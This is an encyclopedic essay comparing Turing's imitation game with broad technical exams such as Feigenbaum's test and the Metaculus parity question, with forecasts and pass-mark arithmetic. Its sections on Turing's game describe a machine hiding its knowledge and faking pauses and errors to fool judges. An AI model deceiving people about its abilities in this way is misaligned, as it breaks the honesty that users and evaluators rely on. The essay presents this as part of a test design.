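# Conversational tests for human-level AI, and whether a test of broad technical knowledge sets the bar too high

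## What a conversational test is and what is in dispute

In a conversational test of machine intelligence, people question a machine, usually by typing, and judge from its replies whether it has some mental ability. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known version in 1950. He called it the imitation game, but most people now call it the Turing test. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. Other conversational tests define success differently. In a broad technical test, interviewers ask open-ended questions on advanced subjects in several fields, and the machine must answer well, whether or not it seems human. People have proposed both kinds of test as ways to recognise human-level machine intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar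 ones.

Suppose a judge asks a machine to explain quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists treat particles as excitations of fields that fill all of space. The machine explains it clearly, so the judge asks why the calculations produce infinities, how physicists remove them, and why the same method runs into trouble with gravity. If the replies stay correct as the questions go beyond the textbook, the judge has learned that the machine can produce and adapt explanations that take a person years of study to master. It is less clear whether the judge has learned anything about how the machine would handle a tenancy dispute or a crying child.

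If the machine struggles with the first question, as nearly every adult would, the judge can conclude that it is not a physicist. But nurses and carpenters are not physicists either, and nobody doubts their intelligence for that reason.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must question them to decide which is which. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Adding "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" wouldn't help her, since the man can type the same thing.

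Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to settle. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman. Modern descriptions usually simplify the test to one machine, one person, and an interrogator who has to work out which is the machine.

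The sample exchanges in the paper are modest. The machine declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, explains that the rules let the computer do everything it can to force a wrong identification, such as pausing for a long time and then making a plausible mistake.

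Turing wrote that the question-and-answer format could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He left out only qualities that a typed conversation cannot test, such as beauty or running speed, because he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. An interrogator in the 1950 game may therefore ask about quantum field theory, and the machine may decline to answer by saying that it stopped studying physics at sixteen.

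Two years later Turing explained the game again on BBC radio, in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, preserved in the script of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jury questions one hidden contestant at a time, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes the contestant is a man. Turing added that condition because jurors afraid of looking foolish could otherwise answer "machine" every time. He also wanted judges who were not experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), a historical study of the game, connects that choice with his wish to challenge critics who were sure of human superiority, since an ordinary person would have to identify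 the machine without seeing it.

Turing said the jurors could ask "anything," as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He added that the questions need not really be questions, any more than questions in a law court are. The machine could use all sorts of tricks to appear more human.

Turing never set a pass mark. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, and some later writers have treated those figures as the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the time limit and percentage as part of a forecast, which anyone running the test can adjust. On the radio in 1952, Turing said success with no questions barred was at least a hundred years away, so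 by his own reckoning the stricter conditions added half a century or more.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science picks out five features of the unrestricted 1950 test:

- The conversation may range over any domain, unlike a test of a system built for one narrow field such as medical diagnosis.
- A machine that does well counts as thinking in the everyday sense of the word.
- A machine that does badly may think all the same.
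- The test is qualitative and discursive. Benchmarks, by contrast, put a standard set of tasks to every system, produce a score and typically compare one machine with another.
- It makes no difference how the machine works inside.

Under the fourth feature, the encyclopedia also rules out the trick questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as asking who was defenceless in "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless". This is hard to reconcile with "Anything", though perhaps a judge who is not an expert on machines would not think of such questions. Either way, the rule restricts the style of questioning and still allows questions about advanced physics.

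A broad technical test has most of the features on this list. It is an open-ended discussion, and the result doesn't depend on what is inside the machine. It differs from Turing's test in what counts as doing well.

### Seeming human and answering well

A judge can score a reply for how human it seems or for how good it is. Much writing on the Turing test does not separate the two. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, adopts the philosopher Ned Block's idea that the test checks for a "sensible sequence of verbal responses", but warns about the word "sensible". A reply can make perfect sense and still expose the machine because it is stilted. Nonsense can also be the right reply, for example when the judge says "Let's see you talk nonsense".

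A question about quantum field theory can produce opposite results on the imitation test and the technical test. Suppose a judge receives three replies: a clear graduate-level lecture that arrives in four seconds, "No idea, sorry, I did history," and a confident but muddled answer about tiny waves. A judge looking for the human will be suspicious of the lecture and comfortable with the other two, while a judge grading the physics will pass only the lecture. A machine may therefore do best in Turing's game by hiding what it knows. Turing himself conceded that a machine might do something worth calling thinking and still lose because it did it differently from a person.

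The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the machine's task is easier or harder depending on the human player's characteristics, such as age or command of the language. If the human player is a physicist, the lecture no longer looks odd, though the four seconds still might, and ignorance starts to look like evasion. An imitation test therefore requires the machine to know some physics when the human players are physicists. The judges must know physics too, because a layman cannot tell the lecture from fluent nonsense. Turing preferred judges with no special knowledge of machines, but that doesn't ensure they know physics.

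A broad technical test still uses experts, but it doesn't require the machine to pass as human. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, put such a test to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces the wording, in which the human contestants are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science.

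### What a pass or a fail can establish

A test is sufficient for an ability if only systems with the ability can pass it, which means it produces no false positives. It is necessary if every system with the ability can pass it, which means it produces no false negatives. A test can have either property without the other.

| | The system has the ability | The system lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
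| **It passes** | Correct pass | False positive (a sufficient test has none) |
| **It fails** | False negative (a necessary test has none) | Correct fail |

Copeland uses breathing to illustrate the difference between a sufficient and a necessary condition. Spontaneous breathing is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, because a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Copeland reads Turing as claiming at most that success in the imitation game is sufficient for thinking, so he denies that Turing was defining "thinking."

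The Turing test can easily produce false negatives, in which an intelligent machine fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would fail as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Shieber does not restate the argument that passing the test is unnecessary for intelligence, because he considers it so clear.

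False positives cause more argument. The simplest example in Shieber's paper is a device that types at random and, by extraordinary luck, gives a plausible reply to every question. Longer or repeated tests make such luck less likely but can't rule it out, which hardly matters in practice. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, a machine that passed many rounds of informed questioning would give people a good prima facie reason to think it intelligent. This is weaker than claiming that passing guarantees intelligence. The more serious worry is that a machine could pass systematically by a method that doesn't involve the ability being tested at all.

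Neither label means anything until someone specifies which ability the test is for. If the quantum field theory questions test graduate-level physics, failing them is strong evidence against that ability, because people with that training can mostly answer them. If they test the general intelligence that ordinary adults have, most people fall in the false-negative cell of the table. A harder test makes a pass more convincing if its difficulty tracks the ability in question. Among people it more or less does, since someone who has mastered field theory can usually also follow a recipe and plan a journey. But a machine may perform far above typical humans in some tasks and far below them in others, and then a harder physics question gives more evidence only about physics.

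### Which human?

"Human-level" means as capable as a human, but this is imprecise because people differ enormously in ability. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like". A human-like system thinks by processes comparable to ours, while a human-level system thinks as well as we do, by whatever means. This distinction doesn't specify which humans the system must match. Any claim that a machine has reached human level depends mostly on the choice of comparison group, the people whose performance sets the pass mark.

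The term AGI raises the same difficulty. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book did not use humans as the standard and described AGI in terms of autonomy, solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones.

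Later definitions mostly have one, though they disagree about where to put it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets this beside an older standard from expert surveys, high-level machine intelligence, under which a system must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Typical human" is ambiguous here. If it means a typical member of each profession, the system must be an adequate physicist, lawyer and accountant all at once, which no person is. If it means a typical person trying each job, the bar is very low, because a typical person cannot carry out most professions.

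Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving people and machines the same tasks across ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, because people who are exceptional in one faculty are seldom exceptional in all of them. A sample of a thousand such adults might not include anyone who could explain quantum field theory at graduate level, so even the stricter standard probably doesn't require this.

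Some theorists think it is a mistake to test for human-level AI at all. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined reference, that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and that "human-level" is therefore a sociological comparison unfit for a theoretical definition. This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "human-level" on its own, but a weaker reason to give up the comparison, because researchers can measure a sociological comparison if it names a specific group of people.

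The argument has become more pressing as machines have improved. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence. As Johnson reports for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the expert tier includes PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and the superhuman tier, which few people reach, includes revolutionary discoveries. They say current models meet the lower two. By this standard, a graduate-level physics interview demands far more than people ask of one another. Passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

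People hold four main views of the technical test. Some think it is fair, because good answers to open-ended questions on hard subjects are difficult to fake, and a machine said to match human intellect should be able to handle what human intellect has produced. Others think it is too hard, because almost no human could pass it. A third group cares less about the pass mark and argues that intermediate AGI systems, whose generality is real but limited, could fail the test and still be impressive and deserve recognition. A fourth group holds that even passing would not be enough, because explaining a theory that physicists have already worked out takes less intelligence than producing it.

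## The case for testing a machine with open-ended technical questions

The case for a broad technical test starts from the difficulty of bluffing someone who knows the subject. Most small talk has no wrong answers, so a machine asked about its weekend could give hundreds of acceptable replies, and it can dodge an awkward question by changing the subject, as people do. Far fewer replies are acceptable when a judge asks why a particular bridge sways in the wind, because an engineer can check the answer and a vague answer counts as a bad one.

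An expert examiner can also keep varying a question. For example, mathematics students learn early on that a continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints reaches a highest value somewhere in that interval. A machine might have stored this theorem and its proof word for word, so the examiner changes the conditions. If the interval leaves out its endpoints, the theorem fails, because the function f(x) = x climbs towards 1 on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 but never reaches it. If the endpoints stay but only fractions count as numbers, the theorem fails again, because the peak may fall at a point such as the square root of one half, which isn't a fraction. Textbooks cover both variations, but the examiner can go on inventing new ones. A machine that only retrieves stored answers will eventually give a wrong one, while a machine that can work out what each condition contributes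 to the proof can keep answering.

A fixed exam is easier to prepare for than open-ended questions. Developers can train a system for it on purpose, or by accident if the questions end up in the training data. Fixed exams also stop being useful quickly. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the language model GPT-4 did barely better than guessing, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) the best models outperformed PhD-level experts eighteen months later. Much of that gain may be real, but a score on a fixed set of questions can't show how much came from preparation. When interviewers choose their own questions on the day, developers can prepare a machine only for whole subjects, and preparing it for all of physics more or less means teaching it physics.

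Finally, a machine taking a graded technical exam has no reason to hide its knowledge, as it may have to in Turing's game. It can give the right answer at once and admit that it is a machine without losing marks.

For these reasons, a good performance is strong evidence that the machine has the technical ability being tested, but it doesn't show how far that ability extends beyond technical questions. An ideal test would have all of these advantages, while real proposals give up some of them to get others.

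### Feigenbaum's test

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped develop expert systems, programs designed to match the best human specialists in a narrow area such as a branch of medicine or the planning of factory operations. By 2003, people had built tens of thousands of them. Some performed at a world-class level, but none could have passed the Turing test.

Feigenbaum, in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, traced this to Turing's judge having to combine many dimensions of intelligence into one verdict on how human the machine seems. He imagined a machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories but very poor at ordinary language, which would be only partially intelligent by Turing's criterion. Feigenbaum thought that Turing's test mostly measures the breadth of a machine's knowledge of human activities and concerns, and that giving a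 computer so much knowledge was an enormous task. He proposed testing the depth of reasoning instead, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". He also considered this more manageable, since computer scientists were better at building reasoning processes than stores of knowledge.

In his version, the organisers first pick three fields (he allowed up to ten) of natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies, the country's elite scientific bodies, plays against the computer. Another member from the same field judges, without knowing which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, much as one would with a colleague, and then tries to identify the human more reliably than by guessing. The organisers may restrict the conversation to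 the field's usual jargon to keep out everyday language.

The machine passes if one of the three judges cannot reliably tell it from the academician. Feigenbaum based this pass mark on a challenge from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who asked for a machine that wins Turing's game 30 per cent of the time. The mark is lenient in one way, because a machine could do badly in astrophysics and computer science and still pass on molecular biology.

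The test would be more lenient still if each judge decided only once. Suppose each judge can pick out the computer 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all three get it right in a single round is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the machine would fool at least one of them nearly half the time. Feigenbaum suggested playing the game several times with different pairs of academicians, and without that repetition the result means little.

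He didn't expect a machine to reach this level in one step. He proposed having it read textbooks in order of difficulty, with stages at the end of an undergraduate degree, a master's, and a PhD. Afterwards the machine would keep up with its field by reading new research, and would retake the test every two years. These stages are an advantage of technical tests, because universities have long experience of telling a good undergraduate from a good doctoral student, while nobody has comparable experience of grading how human a machine seems.

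Feigenbaum's judges are experts, which makes bluffing difficult, but he kept Turing's criterion that the machine wins by resembling a person. He noted that an "ultraintelligent" computer (the statistician I. J. Good's term) would be easy to spot because it would offer sound theories that no human had reached. A machine better than every living astrophysicist would therefore lose the astrophysics round unless it withheld such theories.

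The test also probably doesn't isolate reasoning. Feigenbaum thought the main lesson of expert systems was that knowledge of the field matters far more than powerful methods of reasoning. He wrote that in a medical emergency he would ask to go to Stanford's medical school rather than its mathematics department, which included a winner of the Fields Medal. The medallist would do badly in a medical round of Feigenbaum's test because of a lack of medical knowledge, not weak reasoning. When a machine does badly in such a round, the judge has to work out whether it reasons poorly or hasn't learned the subject.

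### The Metaculus exam

The question that Anthony opened on Metaculus on 1 December 2016 does away with the imitation. It concerns whether a machine will reach parity with humans before 2040, and it defines parity by an exam with these rules:

- Three expert interviewers examine one machine and three people.
- The people are graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from universities that a recognised list places in the top 25 for research. The interviewers have no part in choosing them.
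- For two hours the interviewers put an identical series of questions to all four contestants, by text, image, speech or other electronic means.
- The interviewers choose the questions themselves and design them to favour the humans.
- All four have full access to the internet, but they may not consult other people, and the students cannot reach the machine online.
- A disinterested third party scores the answers blind, without knowing who gave them.
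- The machine wins if it outscores at least two of the three students.

Anthony asked forecasters to assume that somebody will hold such an exam, so they don't have to guess whether anyone will.

Because the scoring is blind and rewards good answers, the machine gains nothing by sounding human, and the rules involve no pretending or guessing. The blogger Scott Alexander missed this in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), where he described an AI that pretends to be a smart human scientist while interviewers try to work out which contestant is which, "So basically a Turing Test." He also cautioned, and this applies to either version, that people do many things besides answering questions, so a pass wouldn't necessarily mean that AI could take over from them.

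The rules also leave the subject of the exam open, so interviewers who want to favour the humans could ask about anything, including everyday situations or pictures that machines tend to misread. Most people who discuss the test assume the questions would cover physics, mathematics and computer science, as the students' fields suggest. But the exam could be broader than a science exam, and harder for a machine with uneven abilities.

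Asking everyone the same questions makes the comparison fair but makes follow-up questions less effective. If one contestant's answer sounds suspiciously polished, the interviewers can't press that contestant alone. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a version of the exam with a 2030 deadline, and that version's creator added that the experts may add new questions during the test. That helps, though presumably every new question still has to go to all four contestants.

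Internet access is now the most dated part of the test. In 2016 it mainly kept interviewers from relying on questions of pure recall and favored contestants who could quickly find and apply unfamiliar material. Today a student with a browser can ask a chatbot. Anthony's rules stop the students from consulting the machine under test but don't mention other AI systems. The three students could therefore pass on answers from those systems, and the exam could end up comparing one AI system with others. The creator of the Manifold version closed this gap by banning other AI systems and asking administrators to remove AI-generated answers from search results.

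These are demanding opponents, and at least one physics graduate of a top-25 university has doubted being able to pass. Forecasters nevertheless expect the machine to win. In February 2021 Alexander called the forecast on this question much bolder than the same site's prediction of a first AGI by 2036. The AGI prediction used easier criteria, such as a score of 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In October 2024 the median forecast on Anthony's question was 97.5 per cent, from 1,386 forecasters. The mean was only 83.2 per cent, so a minority must have thought a win much less likely. The forecast was 96 per cent in September 2025 and again in November, by which time about 2,800 people had taken part. Traders on Manifold put the chance of a win before 2030 at 74 per cent.

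The fall from 97.5 to 96 per cent is small in percentage points, but it cut the odds from 39 to 1 to 24 to 1. The number of forecasters had roughly doubled, so the newcomers may simply have been a little more cautious. Metaculus users also based another question on this one, asking whether the odds of parity would triple within any two months. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies that question. The users meant a jump of that size to show sudden, large progress in AI. From 96 per cent, the forecast would only have to rise to 98.6 per cent to triple the odds.

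These figures are forecasts about one exam, so they don't show near-certainty about human-level AI. Alexander is a careful reader and mistook the exam for a Turing test, so some of the forecasters may have done the same.

### An adversarial Turing test for comparison

One Metaculus question does include a real Turing test. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020) sets several requirements for AGI, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording. The system must reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. As in Anthony's exam, the judges ask difficult questions that favour the humans, but here they aim to unmask the computer as an impostor.

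A flawless physics lecture, which would earn a machine marks in Anthony's exam, could therefore reveal that it is a machine in Barnett's test, at least if the human participants are not physicists. Barnett doesn't specify who they are.

Barnett did want the system to have technical knowledge, but made it a separate requirement from the conversation. The system must average at least 90 per cent accuracy on a set of questions and answers by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Separating the two loses much of what makes a technical interview persuasive, because the open-ended conversation rewards imitation and developers can prepare for the fixed questions in the knowledge test.

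Forecasts for Barnett's question have moved much more than those for Anthony's. In October 2025 the estimated date was October 2033, and in March 2026 it was September 2032. Metaculus showed November 2030 by October 2026 and 15 April 2030 in early December, about three and a half years earlier than the estimate fourteen months before.

Those dates are for meeting all of Barnett's requirements, so they don't show when forecasters expect a machine to pass the conversation. A better guide is a separate question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, which appears beside Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). In September 2025, the estimate for that test was April 2029, more than four years earlier than the October 2025 estimate for Barnett's full list. Only 174 people had answered the question, but the gap suggests that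 forecasters saw something other than conversation, perhaps the robotics, as the slowest part.

### Breadth and depth in the marks

Anthony's pass mark is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose the exam covers physics, mathematics and computer science equally. Each student scores 80 per cent in their own field and 30 per cent in the other two, while the machine scores 50 per cent in all three.

| | Physics | Mathematics | Computer science | Average |
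|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics student | 80 | 30 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics student | 30 | 80 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Computer science student | 30 | 30 | 80 | 46.7 |
| Machine | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The machine beats all three students, even though it scores 30 points below the specialist in every field. It wins on breadth, as a decathlete would beat a sprinter, a shot-putter and a pole-vaulter over ten events. If the students could confer, they would score 80 per cent in every field and win easily, but under the rules each student competes alone.

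A win on the total doesn't guarantee breadth either, because a high score in one field can make up for low scores in others. A machine that scores 100 per cent in mathematics and 25 per cent in each of the other two fields also averages 50 per cent and beats everyone.

The result depends heavily on how well the students do outside their own fields. If each scores x per cent in the other two subjects, the average is (80 + 2x) / 3, which reaches 50 when x is 35. So the machine no longer wins if the students do just five points better in those subjects. They might well manage that, since physicists learn a good deal of mathematics, many of them write programs, and everyone has the internet. If the students scored 60 per cent outside their own fields, they would average 66.7, and the machine would need about 67 per cent in every subject, still well short of the specialists' 80. An all-rounder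 can win without matching any specialist as long as the students are weaker outside their own fields, and the weaker they are there, the lower the score it needs.

The machine would still win if the fields were weighted unequally, unless two of them each carried at least 40 per cent of the marks. With the original marks, a student whose field makes up a share w of the exam scores 30 + 50w per cent overall, so the machine outscores that student whenever w is below 0.4. It needs to beat only two students. Even if every question were about physics, the machine would lose to the physicist but beat the other two by 50 to 30, and so win the exam. It would not win an exam with 45 per cent physics, 45 per cent mathematics and 10 per cent computer science, because the physics and mathematics students would each score 52.5 per cent.

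The example also assumes that the scorer adds all the marks together. This is the natural reading of "outscores", but Anthony didn't state it explicitly. If the scorer compared the machine with the specialist in each field separately, a machine at 50 per cent would lose all three comparisons.

Feigenbaum's test works more like those separate comparisons. Suppose the academicians also score 80 per cent in their own fields. All three judges would probably identify the machine that scores 50 per cent, so it would fail. A machine that matches the specialist in physics but scores zero in everything else would pass, because one judge couldn't tell it from a colleague. In Anthony's exam, that machine would average 26.7 per cent and lose to every student.

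Organisers who want both breadth and depth could add a minimum mark in each field. A minimum of 40 per cent would exclude the machine that knows only physics and the one that excels only at mathematics, while the all-rounder that scores 50 would still pass. But each student would score below that minimum in two of the three fields.

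## The case that the test asks more than human-level intelligence

A physicist who has spent ten years on quantum field theory may know very little about how cells copy their DNA, and most people couldn't explain either at graduate level. People who think a broad technical test is too hard argue roughly as follows:

1. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence.
2. Almost no human can explain advanced theories in several fields.
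3. So something can have human-level intelligence and still fail the test, and a machine's failure doesn't show that it lacks that intelligence.

The conclusion is only that a machine could have human-level intelligence without passing the test. This leaves open what a pass would show, so someone can accept the conclusion and still be very impressed by a machine that passes.

### Whether people are the right standard

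In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous) and argue that nobody should demand more of machines than of people. They acknowledge that some thinkers deny that even humans have general intelligence, but set that view aside.

Some AGI researchers have made part of this case. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) write that human intelligence is "not all that general", because much of it serves situations that recurred during human evolution, such as social life, vision and movement. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same task involves a familiar social situation. For many other problems, they have to use slow methods such as mathematics and programming.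 Quantum field theory consists almost entirely of such problems, so human minds are at their least efficient when working on it. If Pennachin and Goertzel are right, the argument is safer if it is about "human-level" intelligence and omits the word "general".

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that Chen and colleagues' claim depends on redefining AGI. Some older definitions did require a machine to do most human professions, which no individual can. Under those definitions, no person is an example of AGI, so the argument fails for AGI. It still works for human-level intelligence if the standard is one human rather than humanity as a whole.

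The forum post *taboo human level intelligence* recommends avoiding the phrase. It argues that if the phrase meant being the best at everything, no human would have human-level intelligence, and that standard would matter only if humanity coordinated itself perfectly. In the comments, one reader took the phrase to mean the average or median person, and another took it to mean performing at or above the 10th percentile of humans on the tasks under discussion. The original poster thought an AI that passed the median would be no more of a landmark than one with an IQ of 95 or 107. The choice between the commenters' readings hardly matters for graduate physics. Neither the median adult nor one at the 10th percentile can explain quantum field theory, so a machine that knows none of it could meet either standard.

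Some proposed tests are so strict that no single person could pass them. Suppose a machine counts as an AGI only if it can replace people in more than half of all existing jobs. One objection is that nobody could do so many jobs as well as the people who hold them, and that a definition of general intelligence should include the vast majority of humans. A defender could answer that a capable adult might learn more than half of all jobs with a few weeks' training, since many resemble working a till or an assembly line. Whether that is true depends on whether one counts workers or distinct occupations. Cashiers and assembly workers make up a large share of workers but a tiny share of occupations, and few people could learn half the occupations on an official list.

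### How few people would pass

In the same forum debate, a commenter quoted the rules of the Metaculus exam, in which a machine must outscore two of three graduate students, and called the requirement "a pretty high bar". The commenter had a physics degree from a top-25 research university and was "not at all confident" of passing.

This is one person's guess, but the exam's own contestants should feel much the same. If four equally good contestants take the exam, each is equally likely to finish in any place. A contestant outscores at least two of the others only by coming first or second, so even a typical graduate student from one of those universities has only a 50% chance of doing so. These students are already a tiny, highly selected group, and an ordinary adult would do far worse.

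An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a test covers ten graduate-level topics from different fields, and a candidate must answer well on at least seven. Give a person a 10 per cent chance on each topic, which flatters most adults, and assume that the topics are independent, so that success on one says nothing about success on another. There are 120 ways to choose seven topics from ten, 45 ways to choose eight, ten ways to choose nine, and one way to choose all ten. The chance of passing is therefore

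120 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9³ + 45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000091,

or about nine in a million. The same sum with other chances gives very different results:

| Chance of a good answer on each topic | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 88% |

A system with an 80 per cent chance of answering well on any given topic usually passes, although it gets two topics wrong on average. A system with a 50 per cent chance is five times as likely as the person to answer well, but it still fails the test about five times in six.

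The estimate that nine people in a million would pass depends heavily on the independence assumption. If everyone had mastered exactly one of the ten topics, an average of 10 per cent of people would still know each topic, but nobody would pass. If a tenth of the population had mastered all ten topics and everyone else none, a tenth would pass. The highest possible pass rate is one in seven, which would require one person in seven to know exactly seven topics and the rest to know none. When the fields are far apart, real people are probably closer to the first case, which would make nine in a million too high. But if the organisers took seven of the ten topics from physics, a good physicist could pass on those alone.

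The independence assumption matters less for the 80 per cent system. A system that averages eight good answers will pass at least half the time, however its successes cluster. In the worst case, it answers all ten topics well on half its attempts and six on the other half. People pass at most one time in seven, so the system does better than people under any pattern of dependence. The figure of nine in a million, however, depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

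### What a failure shows

If nearly everyone with human-level intelligence fails a test, and everything below that level fails too, then a failure gives almost no information about whether a candidate has human-level intelligence. In the example, 999,991 people in a million fail.

But the people fail mainly because they never studied most of the subjects, and that may not explain a language model's failure. If its training data included the standard textbooks in all ten fields and it still can't explain what is in them, that suggests it uses its training data poorly. The argument from human ignorance is therefore weaker for a machine trained on much of what people have written than for one with something like a human education.

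Older writing on conversational tests often argues that a test, usually one of imitation, can be sufficient without being necessary. Pennachin and Goertzel call the Turing test a "sufficient but not necessary criterion" for AGI, though they note that some theorists doubt it is even sufficient. They think it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to pass for a person in a conversation about ageing or having the flu. They add that a person pretending to be a computer would fail too, because people can't even imitate a pocket calculator without long delays.

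Turing made a similar observation in 1950, writing that a man pretending to be the machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. This led him to concede that a machine might think and still lose the game. He called the objection "very strong" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine plays the game well.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that critics more often called passing the Turing test unnecessary for intelligence than insufficient. To pass, a machine needs a detailed model of human knowledge and habits of thought, and it has to fake typing errors and hide its speed at arithmetic, so the test measures how humanlike the machine is.

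Some of the alternatives in Legg and Hutter's survey also set the bar above ordinary people. Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed counting an agent as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every well-established intelligence test for people. Hardly anyone excels at all of them, so taken literally, the definition excludes most people. Other projects aimed much lower. The first goal of IBM's Joshua Blue project was to pass a "toddler Turing test", and the company Adaptive AI was aiming for roughly the cognitive performance of a small mammal.

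Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, doesn't refer to humans at all. An agent π acts in an environment μ and collects rewards, and its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. An agent that starts with no knowledge of physics can score well if it learns quickly how to earn rewards. Testers who want to favour world knowledge can measure K relative to a body of background material, such as Wikipedia. They then have to state how much knowledge they presuppose, which an interviewer who asks about field theory leaves unstated. Nobody can compute K in general, so a practical version would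 need a substitute.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue, against Pennachin and Goertzel, that AGI requires the ability to converse. They say that definitions which ignore human intelligence are too broad. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then a one-millimetre nematode worm with 302 neurons qualifies, because it can reproduce in a compost heap. They add that almost any useful machine would have to understand people. For example, a robot that moves waste has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles insurance claims has to understand the letters that come with them.

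Landgrebe and Smith also argued, on mathematical grounds, that no computer could ever master human dialogue, and concluded that AGI was impossible. The fluency of later language models has badly undermined that prediction, but their claim that AGI requires conversation doesn't depend on it. That claim gives little support to a technical test, because they want a machine that can talk about an open-ended variety of topics without the other person having to make special allowances. Someone can converse perfectly well without technical knowledge, for example by answering a physics question with "I've no idea, but my neighbour teaches it".

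The criticisms of Turing's test don't apply directly to the technical test either, because a machine can explain a theory without a body or fake typing errors. But passing the technical test isn't necessary for human-level intelligence, because most intelligent people have never learned the material.

### The seagull test

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) uses a parable to illustrate the difference between passing and failing. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers try to define flight, but every definition they try is too broad. Moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, staying up would include clouds and balloons, and having wings and feathers would include penguins. So they devise a test in which they track a real seagull and an inventor's machine on radar screens. They certify that the machine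 can fly only if they can never tell the two apart. They reassure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing". Helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail, and perhaps only seagulls from that island could pass.

French agreed with Turing that a machine which passed the imitation game would have to be intelligent, but he thought nothing could pass without having experienced the world as people do. He based this on questions he called subcognitive, which draw on unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure these recognition times in a group of people the day before the test, and then check which contestant's times matched.

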